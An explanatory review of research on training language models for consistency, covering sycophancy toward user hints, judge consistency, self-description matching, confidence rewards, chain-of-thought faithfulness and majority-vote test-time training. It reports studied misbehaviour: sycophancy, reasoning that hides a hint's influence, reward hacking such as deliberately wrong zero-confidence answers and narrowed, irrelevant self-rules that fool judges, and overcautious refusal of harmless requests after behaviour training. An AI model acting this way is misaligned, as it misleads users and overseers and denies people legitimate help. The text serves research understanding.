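| User suggests an answer (trained) | 23% | 16% | 3% |
| User asks "Are you sure?" | 50% | 39% | 17% |
| Prompt includes an example with a wrong answer | 36% | 28% | 10% |
| Prompt includes an argument for a wrong answer | 67% | 72% | 59% |
| Options appear in a different order | 51% | 48% | 49% |
| Average of all eight untrained cues | 43% | 38% | 27% |

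Training on one cue therefore helped with most of the others. The improvement on "Are you sure?" is especially useful because that question doesn't suggest an answer and comes up within a session. Flawed arguments still misled the model most of the time, and Chua and colleagues suspect that it was copying the reasoning, not just settling on the suggested answer. Bias from option order didn't improve compared with the control, perhaps because there is no sentence for the model to learn to ignore.

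The gains didn't extend to reworded questions. The researchers wrote ten versions of each of 600 questions and measured the spread of the answers in bits, where 0 means every version got the same answer. The spread was 1.01 bits before training and 1.10 afterwards, and the control also scored 1.10. GPT-4 scored 0.76, so a lower spread was possible. So a model can learn to resist a user's opinion and still contradict itself when the wording changes, even though both failures involve different answers to the same question.

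Accuracy on questions without cues fell slightly, from 62.9% to 61.5%, but the control fell to 61.1%, so the drop seems to come from the further training rather than the hints. Accuracy fell more clearly, from 52.4% to 45.0%, on tasks that require the model to repeat a user's mistakes. A model that learns to disregard what users say about the answer may also disregard it when it is part of the task.

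### Old answers and fresh ones

Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) argue in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* that the target answers should come from the model being trained. They applied the same method to four of Google's Gemma models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, and to Gemini 2.5 Flash. For comparison, they also fine-tuned each model on answers that GPT-3.5 Turbo had written for Chua's experiment. These older answers gave worse results on every model, except that the smallest one resisted hints equally well with either set of answers. Training on their own answers made the models resist hints more often without reducing their accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and accuracy rose slightly on the two models with 27 billion parameters.

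Irpan and colleagues also tried DPO, using the model's answer to the clean prompt as the chosen answer and its answer to the prompt with the hint as the rejected one. This worked extremely well on the smallest model but did worse than the other methods on Gemini 2.5 Flash. So results from the same pairs of answers can vary considerably with the training method and the model.

Even fresh answers go out of date during training, because developers collect them once at the start. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, replace the fixed target with a frozen copy of the model. At each step, the model in training answers the prompt with the hint. The frozen copy sees the prompt without the hint and calculates how likely it would have been to write the same answer. For each token yₜ, the model pays

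log q(yₜ | prompt with hint) − log p(yₜ | prompt without hint)

where q is the probability under the model in training, p the probability under the frozen copy, and both also take the earlier tokens of the answer into account. Suppose the user says the answer is C. If the model in training gives C a probability of 60% and the frozen copy gives it 10%, choosing C costs ln 6, or about 1.8. The formula is the KL penalty from ordinary preference training with one change, which is that the older version of the model doesn't see the hint.

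Han and colleagues tested this on three open models with 8 to 30 billion parameters, using about 14,000 pairs of prompts. Before training, the models chose the user's wrong answer 15.4% of the time. This fell to 11.2% after fine-tuning on fixed answers and to 8.1% with the new method. Some of these remaining cases are probably ordinary mistakes, because a model can pick the same wrong answer without any hint. The test questions were new but had the same format and came from the same 57 subjects as the training questions, so the experiment barely tests whether the gains carry over to other kinds of questions.

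Their other experiments covered safety warnings and jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to trick a model into giving harmful help. Across all the experiments, fine-tuning on fixed answers sometimes damaged other abilities, in one case lowering a mathematics test score by 28 points. The new method largely avoided this damage. The 28-point loss is much larger than any that Chua or Irpan reported, so developers shouldn't assume that consistency training does little damage to other abilities just because the target comes from the model itself.

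### Matching the model's internal activity

A hint can change an answer only by changing the numbers that the network computes as it reads the prompt, so Irpan and colleagues tried training on those numbers directly. They first copied the numbers computed for a prompt without a hint into the network while it read the same prompt with one. This raised the share of questions on which the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 avoided the user's wrong answer from 49% to 86%. Copying the numbers at only one layer raised it to 65%.

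Copying isn't possible in normal use, because a system doesn't have a clean version of every prompt, so the researchers trained the models to produce similar activity without help. The quantity that training reduces is the average, over layers and tokens, of

‖ h(prompt with hint) − h₀(prompt without hint) ‖²

where h is the list of numbers at one layer and one token in the model being trained, and h₀ is the same list in the model before training. The average covers only the tokens that the two prompts share at the end, since training on all of them made the models' behaviour unstable. This method reduced sycophancy about as well as training on answers did, and it never showed the model an answer.

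Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, compared the two methods with two new ones. One matches activity inside a layer's feed-forward units, which process each token separately, and the other matches attention, which controls how much each token draws on earlier ones. The table averages results over five open models with 4 to 27 billion parameters. They measured the pull of a hint as in Chua's experiment. On the older Anthropic test of sycophancy, a score of 50% is neutral.

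| What training matches | Pull of a hint on MMLU questions | Anthropic sycophancy test | MMLU accuracy without hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (before training) | 35.0% | 90.3% | 68.2% |
| Answers | 32.3% | 79.3% | 68.0% |
| Activity between layers | 0.4% | 79.7% | 68.1% |
| Feed-forward units | 3.5% | 83.8% | 67.9% |
| Attention | 2.7% | 83.9% | 68.8% |

All three internal methods almost eliminated the effect of a hint without reducing accuracy, but the models remained very sycophantic on the other test. Matching answers appears to do best on that test only because of Gemma 3 27B, which fell from 91.7% to 46.2%. The other four models averaged 90.0% before and 87.5% after.

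Matching answers did far worse here than in the two earlier papers. Gautam and colleagues used 4,000 prompts and trained only a small set of added parameters, which may explain part of the difference. The method, the models and the amount of data all affect the result, so the strong figures from any one of these experiments may not be typical.

If the uncued answer is wrong, using it as a target teaches the model to give the same wrong answer even when a user hints at the right one. *Consistency Training Is Not Neutral to Alignment* found that several kinds of consistency training generally increased sycophancy in models that developers had deliberately trained to misbehave.

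### Following the consequences of a fact

Copying an answer from one prompt to another works only when both should get the same answer. The two questions about promises need different answers that fit together, and so do most logically related questions, such as those about the Meiji era. Pres and colleagues describe the requirement as equivariance, which means that a change in the input should cause a matching change in the output. If f is the model, g the change to the input and g′ the matching change to the output, then

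f(g(x)) = g′(f(x))

Ignoring a hint is the special case in which g adds the hint and g′ does nothing.

The matching rule for two statements that contradict each other should only forbid a model from accepting both. Pres and colleagues propose that the model's verdicts on the statements should contradict each other too. Taken literally, this would penalise a model for rejecting both "Seinfeld premiered on ABC" and "Seinfeld premiered on CBS", even though both are false.

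Akyürek and colleagues developed an early method of this kind, deductive closure training, in 2024. The model generates statements related to a fact, a consistency check selects some of them, and the model then trains on those. Pres and colleagues treat this method as close to one round of moving the model towards the nearest consistent distribution.

If the developer starts from a trusted fact, that fact stays fixed and the model's other answers have to fit it. Otherwise, the model's own confidence determines the training target. Suppose a model judges three statements in separate queries. It gives a 70% chance that whales are mammals, 95% that mammals breathe air and 40% that whales breathe air. Accepting the first two and rejecting the third is a contradiction. If we treat the three judgements as independent, the most probable consistent set accepts all three statements, with a probability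 of 0.7 × 0.95 × 0.4, or about 0.27. Rejecting only the two statements about whales has a probability of 0.3 × 0.95 × 0.6, or about 0.17. The model would therefore learn that whales breathe air, which it had wrongly judged unlikely.

But if the model had been only 50% sure that whales are mammals, the probabilities would be 0.19 and 0.29. The model would then learn that whales are not mammals and don't breathe air, which is consistent but false. Lin and colleagues' repaired maps had the same weakness.

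Whether a model trained on some logical relations will respect others is less clear. Pres and colleagues hope so, by analogy with instruction training, which makes models follow kinds of instructions that weren't in the training data. One reason for caution is that training GPT-3.5 Turbo to resist hints didn't help it with reworded questions, which are more closely related to hints than negations or reversed facts are. Training on a statement's consequences also covers only the consequences that a person or the model thinks to write down, so it is partly a way of producing more training data, which is how Pres and colleagues describe some of these methods.

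They accept that strict consistency could make a model worse at tasks that need flexibility, and say it is still unclear when it does. In a small example from Chua's experiment, the model did worse on tasks that required repeating a user's mistakes. A rule that forces related questions to have related answers could do similar harm when the context changes the right answer, such as in a question about whales in a story where whales are fish.

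### Making a model's writing match its judging

Closing the generator-evaluator gap doesn't require a second question, because the model's answer can be compared with its own judgement of that answer. Li, Shrivastava and colleagues, who measured the gap in 2023, also proposed a training method to close it. According to Pres and colleagues, the method follows the same pattern of sampling, filtering and fine-tuning. The model writes an answer and judges it in a separate prompt, and the examples where the answer and judgement agree become training data.

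Agreement can improve because the writing moves towards the judging, or the other way round. Pres and colleagues give a formula for moving the writing. If v is the model's rating of its own answer y to prompt x, training raises

v · log q(y | x)

Suppose a model answers "Prague" when asked for a capital on the Danube, but rates that answer 0 and "Vienna" 1. Training then rewards it for making "Vienna" more likely and gives it nothing for "Prague". The method therefore depends on the model judging answers better than it writes them, as Pres and colleagues say. Models often do, but the method fails when a model makes the same mistake in both roles, as the models in the test on medical images tended to do.

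That formula uses only answers that the model writes, whereas *RankAlign* treats the gap as a difference between the writer's and the judge's rankings of all the candidates. These rankings can differ even when the model writes "Vienna" and approves of it. If the judge rates "Bratislava" above "Prague", the writer should also be more likely to produce "Bratislava", even if it would rarely produce either. With a reward for matching rankings, the model could learn from every pair of candidates, but it would also learn every mistake in the judge's ranking.

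### Training a judge to agree with itself

Since so much depends on the judge, another option is to make the judge more consistent. *ConsistRM* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to compare two answers, write a critique and pick the better answer. The training target is the model's own usual verdict rather than raters' choices.

For each pair of answers, the judge gives eight verdicts, each scored −1 if it favours the first answer and +1 if it favours the second. Training adds the average of these scores to the average of the pair's labels from earlier rounds, and the sign of the total becomes the new label. Suppose five verdicts favour the first answer and three the second, for an average of −0.25. If two of three earlier labels favoured the second answer, their average is +0.33. The total is +0.08, so the new label favours the second answer even though most of the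 current verdicts favour the first. A verdict receives a reward of 1 if it matches the new label and −1 if it doesn't. A matching verdict receives another 0.1 if its critique is among those most similar to the rest. If the total is zero, no verdict receives a reward.

The table shows average accuracy over five benchmarks for reward models. The comparison with majority voting uses only the current verdicts, without the earlier labels or the bonus for similar critiques.

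| Training | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 70.9% |
| Reinforcement learning on human labels | 69.8% | 72.5% |
| Reinforcement learning on majority votes | 69.5% | 71.7% |
| ConsistRM | 71.0% | 73.5% |

The judge seemed to learn more from its own verdicts than from human labels, which is surprising, but the differences are small and human labels still played a part. Before training, Liang and colleagues removed every example on which all eight of the model's verdicts matched the human label. This left the harder examples, but selecting them required the labels the method is meant to do without.

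Remembering earlier verdicts seems to matter most. Removing it lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's average by 3.2 points, while removing the bonus for similar critiques lowered it by 1.3. The share of labels that matched human labels rose from 80% to 92% during training. The method works because the judge was already right most of the time, so its usual verdict was a better guide than any single one. If a judge is usually wrong, the same procedure would make it wrong more consistently.

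The judge also became more consistent in a way that training hadn't directly rewarded. Before training, Qwen3-4B gave the right verdict with the two answers in either order on 69.7% of pairs in the RewardBench benchmark. This rose to 71.4% after training on human labels and to 74.2% with ConsistRM. Accuracy in a single order rose only from 78.6% to 80.3%, so most of the improvement came from the judge being less affected by the order. In Chua's result, by contrast, learning to ignore hints didn't reduce sensitivity to option order.

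Gains may also carry over to other subjects. The 4-billion-parameter judge scored 66.6% on comparisons of computer code, against 62.1% for the version trained on human labels. Liang and colleagues don't give the untrained model's score, so we can't tell how much either version improved. But with Qwen3-14B, ConsistRM scored 1.8 points lower than training on human labels did on a test of whether style misleads the judge.

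A judge that gives the same verdict whichever answer comes first would be a better source of rewards, because uneven errors on related prompts lead a single-answer reward to favour contradictions. But this consistency is only between a judge's verdicts on the same pair of answers. Liang and colleagues tested their models only as judges and didn't use them to train another model. Their tests therefore don't show whether a chatbot trained on these verdicts would stop telling one user that promises matter and another that breaking one was fine. That would still depend on whether the judge ever sees the two answers together.

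## Can a model be rewarded for matching its own account of itself?

When asked how it handles requests that encourage discrimination, Llama 3.1 8B says it won't respond to ones that invoke stereotypes or discrimination. When asked separately to argue that people should ignore non-Western thinkers, it writes the argument. Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) use this contradiction in *Self-CTRL* to introduce a training method that rewards a model when its description of its own behaviour matches what it does. The method applies the joint objective to two different kinds of answer, a description of how the model treats a class of requests and a response to a single request from that class.

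Changing either the model's behavior or its account of that behavior would end the contradiction. Llama could refuse to write the argument, or it could stop claiming that it refuses. The chatbot in the savings conversation could stop recommending shares for the deposit, or it could tell the user from the start that it sometimes recommends shares for money the user will soon need. The first change protects the deposit, while the second only warns the user about the chatbot, though that still helps someone deciding whether to take its advice.

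### Changing the description or the behaviour

For each pair of prompts, the model describes itself in one query and responds to the request in a separate one. A judge or a formula then scores how well they fit. Explanation training uses this score to change the description, behaviour training uses it to change the response, and mixed training changes both. Training reduces

λ · L(behaviour) + (1 − λ) · L(explanation)

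where each L is a loss that falls as the two answers fit better. λ is 0 for explanation training, 1 for behaviour training and 0.5 for the mixture. (In the joint objective, λ set how much consistency counted. Here it only divides the training between the two answers.)

The method updates the descriptions by holding the model's most likely response to the request fixed. The model writes several candidate descriptions, and the judge scores each one against that response. Training makes candidates that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. Suppose Llama has written the argument against non-Western thinkers, and six of its eight candidate descriptions describe it as refusing all discriminatory requests. The judge gives each of those six 0.1 and gives 0.9 to each of the other two, which describe Llama only as refusing to call for violence. The average is 0.3,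 so training makes the two narrower descriptions more likely. The method updates the behaviour by holding one description fixed and comparing several responses.

Pres and colleagues count a description as good if it helps someone else predict what the model will do. They give the example of a model that refuses every prompt containing the word "bomb" and no others. This would be a foolish policy, but if the model described it accurately, its developers would know where to expect mistakes. Explanation training can therefore succeed completely without making the model behave any better.

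### Coins with a known bias

It is hard to judge whether a response fits a rule written in ordinary language, so the researchers first tried the method on a task that a formula can score. They made up 100 named coins, each with its own probability of heads between 0.1 and 0.9, and fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to write out flips of each coin. The training data also included the probability for 50 of the coins, written as a short Python function, but only flips for the other 50.

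After this fine-tuning, the model could imitate the coins, but it could state a coin's probability reliably only if the training data had stated it. The researchers then applied explanation training to 40 of the coins for which it had seen only flips. The model wrote a sequence of flips and, in separate queries, made ten guesses at the coin's probability of heads. A guess p scored

(h · ln p + t · ln(1 − p)) / (h + t)

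where h and t are the numbers of heads and tails in the model's own sequence. If the sequence has 70 heads and 30 tails, a guess of 0.7 scores −0.61, a guess of 0.5 scores −0.69 and a guess of 0.9 scores −0.76. The best guess is always the share of heads in the sequence, so the model can learn to report its own habit without anyone telling it the answer.

The last ten coins, which were not used in the consistency training, tested whether the skill carried over. On these, the fit between the stated bias and the share of heads in the model's own flips rose from an R² of 0.24 to 0.64. An R² of 1 means every statement is exact, and 0 means the statements are no better than giving every coin the average bias. On the 40 training coins, R² rose from −0.23 to 0.65, so the model's statements were at first less accurate than using the average.

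The researchers also trained a comparison model on the stated probabilities of all 90 other coins. Its R² on the last ten was 0.62, so on this measure the model trained on its own flips did about as well as one trained on the answers. The comparison model was also slightly ahead, at 0.69 against 0.63, when the researchers scored both models against the coins' true probabilities instead of the model's flips, but ten coins are too few to rank the two methods.

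### Rules for handling requests

In the second experiment, Pres and colleagues used requests from SpecEval, which tests whether models follow their developers' published rules. They grouped 46 of its principles into ten kinds of request, such as those involving privacy or hate speech, and trained Llama on 756 requests from eight of them. For each kind, they asked Llama to say in two or three sentences what it would and would not generate, and under what conditions.

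Eight judges scored each response on whether it complied with the rule. All eight were Llama without the new training, and they differed only in their instructions. Four were instructed to follow a school of ethics, based on overall well-being, duty, virtue or care for relationships, and the other four were each instructed to reject one of those schools. A judge's score was its probability of answering "yes" divided by its combined probability of answering "yes" or "no", and the reward was the average of the eight scores. The researchers expected judges with opposed instructions to disagree about what satisfies a vague rule and agree about a precise one. Disagreement can lower the reward. For example, if four judges score a response 0.9 and the others score it 0.3, the reward is only 0.6.

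They then tested the rules with an outside model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. In one test, Gemini read Llama's rule and wrote new requests, some that Llama should refuse under the rule and some that it should answer. In another, Gemini predicted whether Llama would refuse each of 400 borderline requests, first without the rule and then with it. The second row of the table shows the share of Gemini's errors that the rule removed, and a negative figure means the rule made its predictions worse. HarmBench is a benchmark of harmful requests, and a failure means the model complied with one.

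| | Before | Explanation training | Mixed | Behaviour training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refused when its rule said it would | 36% | 92% | 91% | 62% |
| Share of Gemini's errors removed by the rule | −0.09 | 0.81 | 0.66 | −0.29 |
| HarmBench failures | 15% | a smaller fall | 3.5% | 0.5% |
| Harmless requests refused | 1–3% | 3% | 7% | 10% |

Explanation training made Llama's rules much more informative. Gemini's accuracy on the borderline requests, calculated from the paper's figures, was about 73% without the new rule and 95% with it. Llama also answered 99% of the new requests that its rule predicted it would answer.

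Behaviour training nearly eliminated the HarmBench failures, but refusals of harmless requests rose from 1% to 10%. (The paper's discussion of explanation training implies a starting rate of 3%, so the rise may be a little smaller.) Harmless requests greatly outnumber harmful ones in ordinary use, and users would notice if a chatbot refused one in ten of them, although Pres and colleagues call the shift small. In one example, a user writing a story about a girl bullied at school wanted some harsh comebacks for her. After behaviour training, Llama refused and offered gentler alternatives. After mixed training, it wrote a firm but polite reply for the girl.

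General knowledge seemed intact, since accuracy on MMLU stayed within about two points of the original 62%. But the test had only 200 questions, so it could easily have missed a drop of a few points.

In their earlier position paper, Pres and colleagues suggested that changing a model's description and changing its behaviour should help each other, because well-behaved models are easier to describe and models that describe themselves well are easier to control. Behaviour training only partly supports this. After Llama was trained, Gemini predicted its behaviour more accurately without the rule (78.5%, up from 73.0%), but reading the rule lowered Gemini's accuracy to about 72%. The researchers think the untrained rules were so vague that fitting behaviour to them pushed Llama towards general caution, which an outsider could guess without reading any rule.

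Behaviour training may not need the stated rule. Pres and colleagues trained another copy of Llama by asking a judge only whether it would endorse giving the response itself. This copy did slightly better than the behaviour-trained one on the requests that Gemini wrote. They suggest that Llama already had some usable knowledge of its own standards, and that a single written rule narrowed the reward. If so, a single-answer reward can produce much of the same improvement without comparing the response with anything else the model has said.

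### Rules that fit too easily

Without safeguards, Llama tended to give the same rule, "be safe", for every kind of request. A judge can read this rule as permitting almost any response, so it scores well but gives a user no useful information. To prevent this, the researchers merged overlapping principles into the ten kinds of request, so that one general rule would not suit them all. They also asked for specific criteria and used eight judges, so that no single reading of a rule would decide the score.

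Behaviour training offers another easy way out, because a model that claims to refuse everything, and does refuse everything, is perfectly consistent. The researchers therefore rewarded each response with

jury score + 0.4 · engagement score

A separate judge gives the engagement score, which is high if the response attempts the request or refuses when the rule requires it. When the jury gives a refusal and an answer the same score, the answer's reward can be up to 0.4 higher. But an unjustified refusal still gets the higher reward if the jury scores it higher by more than that difference. The researchers also mixed in ordinary instruction-following examples. When they trained only one of the two answers, they added a penalty to keep the other from drifting.

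These measures did not prevent a subtler failure. One user asked Llama to read university applicants' personal statements and flag minority candidates who might struggle with the programme's traditional values. Before explanation training, Llama agreed to help, although its rule prohibited content that promotes discrimination, and none of the eight judges found the answer and the rule consistent. After the training, Llama still agreed to help, but its rule for such requests instead prohibited suicide instructions, recipes for illegal explosives and the addresses of public figures. All eight judges found this answer and rule consistent.

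Something similar happened with requests about human control over AI. Llama's new rule for these prohibited hacking credit card systems and describing suicide methods, but not writing a policy that gives an AI assistant the final say over a company's priorities. The judges were instructed to answer "no" if a rule was irrelevant to the request, but all eight answered "yes" for this rule, which was plainly irrelevant.

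The narrowed rules are specific and may well be true, but they don't cover the request being considered. They also make the rise from 36% to 92% less impressive, because Gemini wrote its requests to suit whatever rule Llama had given. One rule from explanation training prohibited instructions for creating a deadly pandemic, so Gemini asked how to engineer a virus. Llama would probably have refused that before training too. A rule from behaviour training prohibited giving out identification numbers, so Gemini asked for a sample passport number for an imaginary Canadian, and it is much less clear whether Llama would have refused that. The 400 borderline requests are a better test because they were the same for every version of Llama. Even on those, a narrow rule could help Gemini simply because it implies that Llama answers nearly everything.

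Much of the trouble is that the judges decided only whether a response broke the rule, and neither helping to screen the applicants nor refusing to would break a rule against graphic violence. After mixed training, Llama's rule covered mainly graphic violence and sexual content, yet Llama refused the screening request, which someone who had read the rule would not have expected. The jury gave this refusal full marks as well.

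Pres and colleagues had first asked the judges to estimate how likely each response was under the rule, which would have been closer to the coin experiment. The estimates barely varied, and it was hard to keep the judges from rating how good a response was instead of whether it followed from the rule. The researchers consider the weaker question they used instead to be their method's biggest limitation, and expect larger judge models to do better.

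Even with better judges, the method would need suitable training requests. Qwen3-8B, the second model tested, complied with most of the requests from the start, so its judges agreed almost unanimously and a vague rule could score as well as a precise one. Explanation training improved Gemini's predictions only modestly, and Qwen's refusals remained hard to predict from its rules. Behaviour training and mixed training did make Qwen safer on HarmBench. The researchers recommend adding requests close to the line between refusing and complying, but they haven't tested this. They also expect the method to miss rare behaviour, because it can only correct a description that conflicts with a response sampled during training.

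### Rewarding accurate confidence

A model also makes a claim about itself when it says how sure it is. Under the usual verifiable reward, a lucky guess earns as much as knowledge, and claiming certainty costs nothing. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model state its confidence, q, as a number from 0 to 1 after each answer. The reward is then

c − (q − c)²

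where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The squared term is the Brier score, which dates from a 1950 paper on checking weather forecasts.

Suppose a model dates a painting to 1911 and has a 60% chance of being right. The last column of the table shows its average reward.

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.20 |
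| 90% | 0.99 | −0.81 | 0.27 |
| 60% | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0.36 |
| 30% | 0.51 | −0.09 | 0.27 |

If p is the chance that the answer is right and q is the model's stated confidence, the average reward is p² − (q − p)². For any given answer, this is highest when q equals p, so the model does best by stating its real chance of being right. The average reward is then p², which grows with p, so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

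Other scoring rules can fail here. If the penalty uses the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual outcome, an honest model with a 30% chance of being right earns −0.31 on average. It could earn 0 by deliberately answering wrong with zero confidence. Damani and colleagues tested both rules in a guessing game with five options. With the logarithm, the model learned to give an invalid answer with zero confidence nearly every time and got nothing right. With the Brier score, it was right 34.4% of the time. On ordinary questions, the logarithm caused no such collapse, but accuracy fell to zero when Damani and colleagues dropped the reward for correctness and kept only the Brier score.

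For the main experiments, the researchers trained a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters on either mathematics problems or a modified version of HotpotQA. HotpotQA questions require combining facts from several paragraphs, and the researchers had removed some of the necessary paragraphs. To measure calibration error, they grouped answers by stated confidence and averaged the gap between that confidence and the share of answers that were right. In the table, the first figure in each pair is for the ordinary reward and the second is for the confidence reward.

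| Test | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 63.0% → 62.1% | 0.37 → 0.03 |
| Mathematics | 72.9% → 72.7% | 0.26 → 0.10 |
| Other question sets, after HotpotQA training | 53.9% → 56.2% | 0.46 → 0.21 |
| Other question sets, after mathematics training | 52.5% → 50.9% | 0.49 → 0.25 |

The model with the ordinary reward wasn't trained to state its confidence, so it is a weak baseline. Damani and colleagues also trained a separate model to estimate whether the first one was right. This separate model's calibration error was 0.07 on HotpotQA and 0.10 on mathematics, so the confidence reward's advantage on familiar questions is small. The separate model did somewhat worse on the other question sets, with errors of 0.24 and 0.33, and it requires running a second large model.

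Asking a model to reflect on its uncertainty reduced its calibration error much less than training it with a confidence reward. On HotpotQA, the prompt lowered the error of the model trained with the ordinary reward only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the confidence reward had an error of 0.09 even when the researchers told it to skip the reflection.

The confidence reward checks a claim against an answer key, so it can't help with advice about promises. It also scores one answer at a time. A model could date the painting to 1911 with 70% confidence in one answer and to 1912 with 60% confidence in another, although the probabilities of the two dates can't add up to more than 100%.

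Damani and colleagues measured this kind of contradiction by sampling several answers to each question and adding up the average confidence in each different answer. After training with the confidence reward, the totals for HotpotQA clustered around 1. On unfamiliar question sets they tended to exceed 1, though by less than with the ordinary reward. A well-calibrated model can still have totals above 1. For example, a model that is right half the time and always reports 50% confidence has no calibration error, but if it gives three different answers to one question, its total is 1.5.

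### Reasoning that admits the influence of a hint

A model also gives an account of itself in the reasoning it writes before its answer, but that account is often incomplete. A hint may change the answer without appearing in the reasoning. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) reward reasoning that lets a second model, the simulator, predict how the first would have answered a different version of the question.

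In one example, a woman asks whether it was morally unacceptable to eat the doughnut her husband had been saving, and adds that she thinks the answer is no. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b answers "no" when the prompt includes her opinion and "yes" when it doesn't. Before training, the model's reasoning describes the offence as minor and doesn't mention that her opinion determined the answer. After training, the model first reasons that eating the doughnut was unacceptable, then writes that it will "adjust my response to align with your perspective", and answers "no".

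The simulator sees the question with the hint, the reasoning and the answer, and predicts the answer without the hint. The reasoning passes if the prediction is right. The model therefore has to admit a hint's influence when there is one, and avoid claiming it when there isn't. If the reasoning fails, an untrained copy of the model rewrites it, with up to ten attempts to produce a version that passes. Training then reduces

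−R · log q(good reasoning and answer | x) − 0.4 · R · log(1 − q(bad reasoning and answer | x))

which makes the passing version more likely and the failing one less likely. (The full formula also includes a tiny constant to keep the second logarithm finite.) R is the example's weight, which the researchers set to 5 when reading the reasoning changed whether the simulator was right. In most cases where the reasoning helped, the hint had changed the model's answer. The training therefore also rewards giving in to hints, and Hase and Potts warn that a weight above 5 can make the model do so more often.

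On a set of questions about whether one sentence follows from another, the simulator detected 12% of the answers that a hint had changed before training and 87% afterwards. It wrongly blamed the hint less than 3% of the time. For most comparisons, the paper combines the two abilities in one score,

√(share of influenced answers detected × share of other answers correctly left alone)

A simulator that always blamed the hint would score zero. Training raised this score by 31 to 48 points on four datasets. (The detection figures would imply a rise of at least 57 points, so they may come from a different average.)

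Training raised Qwen3-235B's score by about 36 points, while explaining the test in a prompt raised it by about 11. Accuracy usually changed by no more than a point or two. In a separate experiment with a smaller gpt-oss model, training on one question set also raised the score on three others by 28 to 47 points.

The improvement didn't extend to hints against an answer, such as a fake code comment that marks an option as incorrect. For Qwen3-235B, training on such hints raised the score only from 53% to 57%, while training on hints in favour of an answer raised it from 34% to 72%. Hase and Potts suspect this is because language models have difficulty with negation.

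Gains were also much smaller when the simulator had to predict the answer to a related question, such as one about a mixture of gases instead of minerals, with accuracy rising by about 2 points. On two of the four datasets, the improvement came from more predictable answers rather than better reasoning, and on MMLU there was no improvement. Part of the difficulty may be that the model can't predict how the question will change. When the researchers put a hint only in the second question, the model could only guess which hint to discuss in its reasoning. Training on hints didn't help with related questions either.

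Even when the method works, the model stays sycophantic. Chua and colleagues trained a model to give the same answer with and without a hint, whereas Hase and Potts let the hint change the answer as long as the reasoning shows that it did. That helps developers who check the reasoning for sycophancy. But the woman who ate the doughnut still gets the "no" she hoped for, and if she skips the reasoning, she won't know that the model would otherwise have answered "yes".

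## What can go wrong when consistency itself is rewarded?

Rewarding a model for consistency can leave its faults in place, as in the doughnut example. It can also make them worse when the training target comes from the model's own answers. If a model usually gets something wrong, rewarding it for agreeing with itself can teach it to get that thing wrong every time.

### Rewarding the most common answer

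Majority voting began as a way to pick one answer from a finished model. In test-time reinforcement learning, which Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) introduced in *TTRL*, the vote becomes a reward. The model answers a question 64 times. An answer earns 1 if it matches the most common one and 0 if it doesn't. ("Test-time" means that the model trains on the test questions themselves, without the correct answers.)

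Suppose a model dates a painting to 1912 in 45% of its answers, to the correct year, 1911, in 30%, and to other years in the rest. 1912 gets the most votes, so only that answer earns a reward. With a KL penalty of strength β = 1, the formula from the promise example multiplies the rewarded answer's probability by about 2.7 before rescaling. Suppose also that each round starts from the model the previous round produced.

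| Rounds of training | 1912 (wrong) | 1911 (right) | Other years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45% | 30% | 25% |
| 1 | 69% | 17% | 14% |
| 2 | 86% | 8% | 6% |
| 3 | 94% | 3% | 3% |
| 5 | 99% | 0.4% | 0.4% |

The model now gives the same wrong answer almost every time. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves more generally that this kind of reward drives the probability of the model's most likely answer towards 1, whether or not that answer is true. If the model had started with 1911 at 45% and 1912 at 30%, the same five rounds would have made it right 99% of the time.

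Taking more votes doesn't help. For a question with two possible answers, *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that the chance of m votes missing the model's true majority is at most

exp(−2m · (ρ − ½)²)

where ρ is the probability that the model gives the right answer. If ρ is 0.4, the wrong answer wins at least 72% of votes with 64 samples, and at least 98% with 200. A bigger sample only identifies the model's mistake more reliably.

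The damage also becomes hard to undo. After five rounds, a fresh batch of 64 answers has only about a one in four chance of containing 1911. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes its title from this kind of failure. A survey, *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), describes a safeguard called TTRL-Guard, which detects signs that correct answers are disappearing from the vote and intervenes before a wrong majority takes hold. But the survey points out that the reward still depends on the model's own answers.

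### When voting helped and when it collapsed

Majority-vote training has often worked well. Zuo and colleagues raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics competition, from 12.9% to 40.2%. Across six models, average accuracy on four tests rose by 8 to 24 points. Some models ended up much more accurate than their initial majority votes. This is possible because the method takes a new vote at each step, so training that improves a model on some questions can also make its majority answers to others more accurate.

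The AIME result is surprising because the majority answer was right only 37% of the time at the start. Zuo and colleagues call their explanation a "lucky hit". Even when the majority answer is wrong, if the model's wrong answers are scattered, most of them differ from it and correctly earn a reward of 0. By this count, 92% of the rewards were right.

That figure is less reassuring than it seems. Suppose the model gives the right answer 5% of the time, one wrong answer 17% of the time, and many different wrong answers otherwise. The vote picks the common wrong answer, and the other wrong answers correctly earn no reward. So 78% of the rewards are right, but training makes only the common wrong answer more likely. Scattered mistakes may limit the damage on such a question, but the improvement has to come from elsewhere, such as questions on which the vote was right.

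The model's initial ability mattered in another test, on mathematics problems graded by difficulty. A 1.5-billion-parameter model's score rose from 26% to 71% on the easiest problems, but only from 22% to 39% on the hardest. Its answers to the easiest problems also shrank from 2,339 tokens to 624, so part of the gain may have come from learning to finish within the 3,072-token limit.

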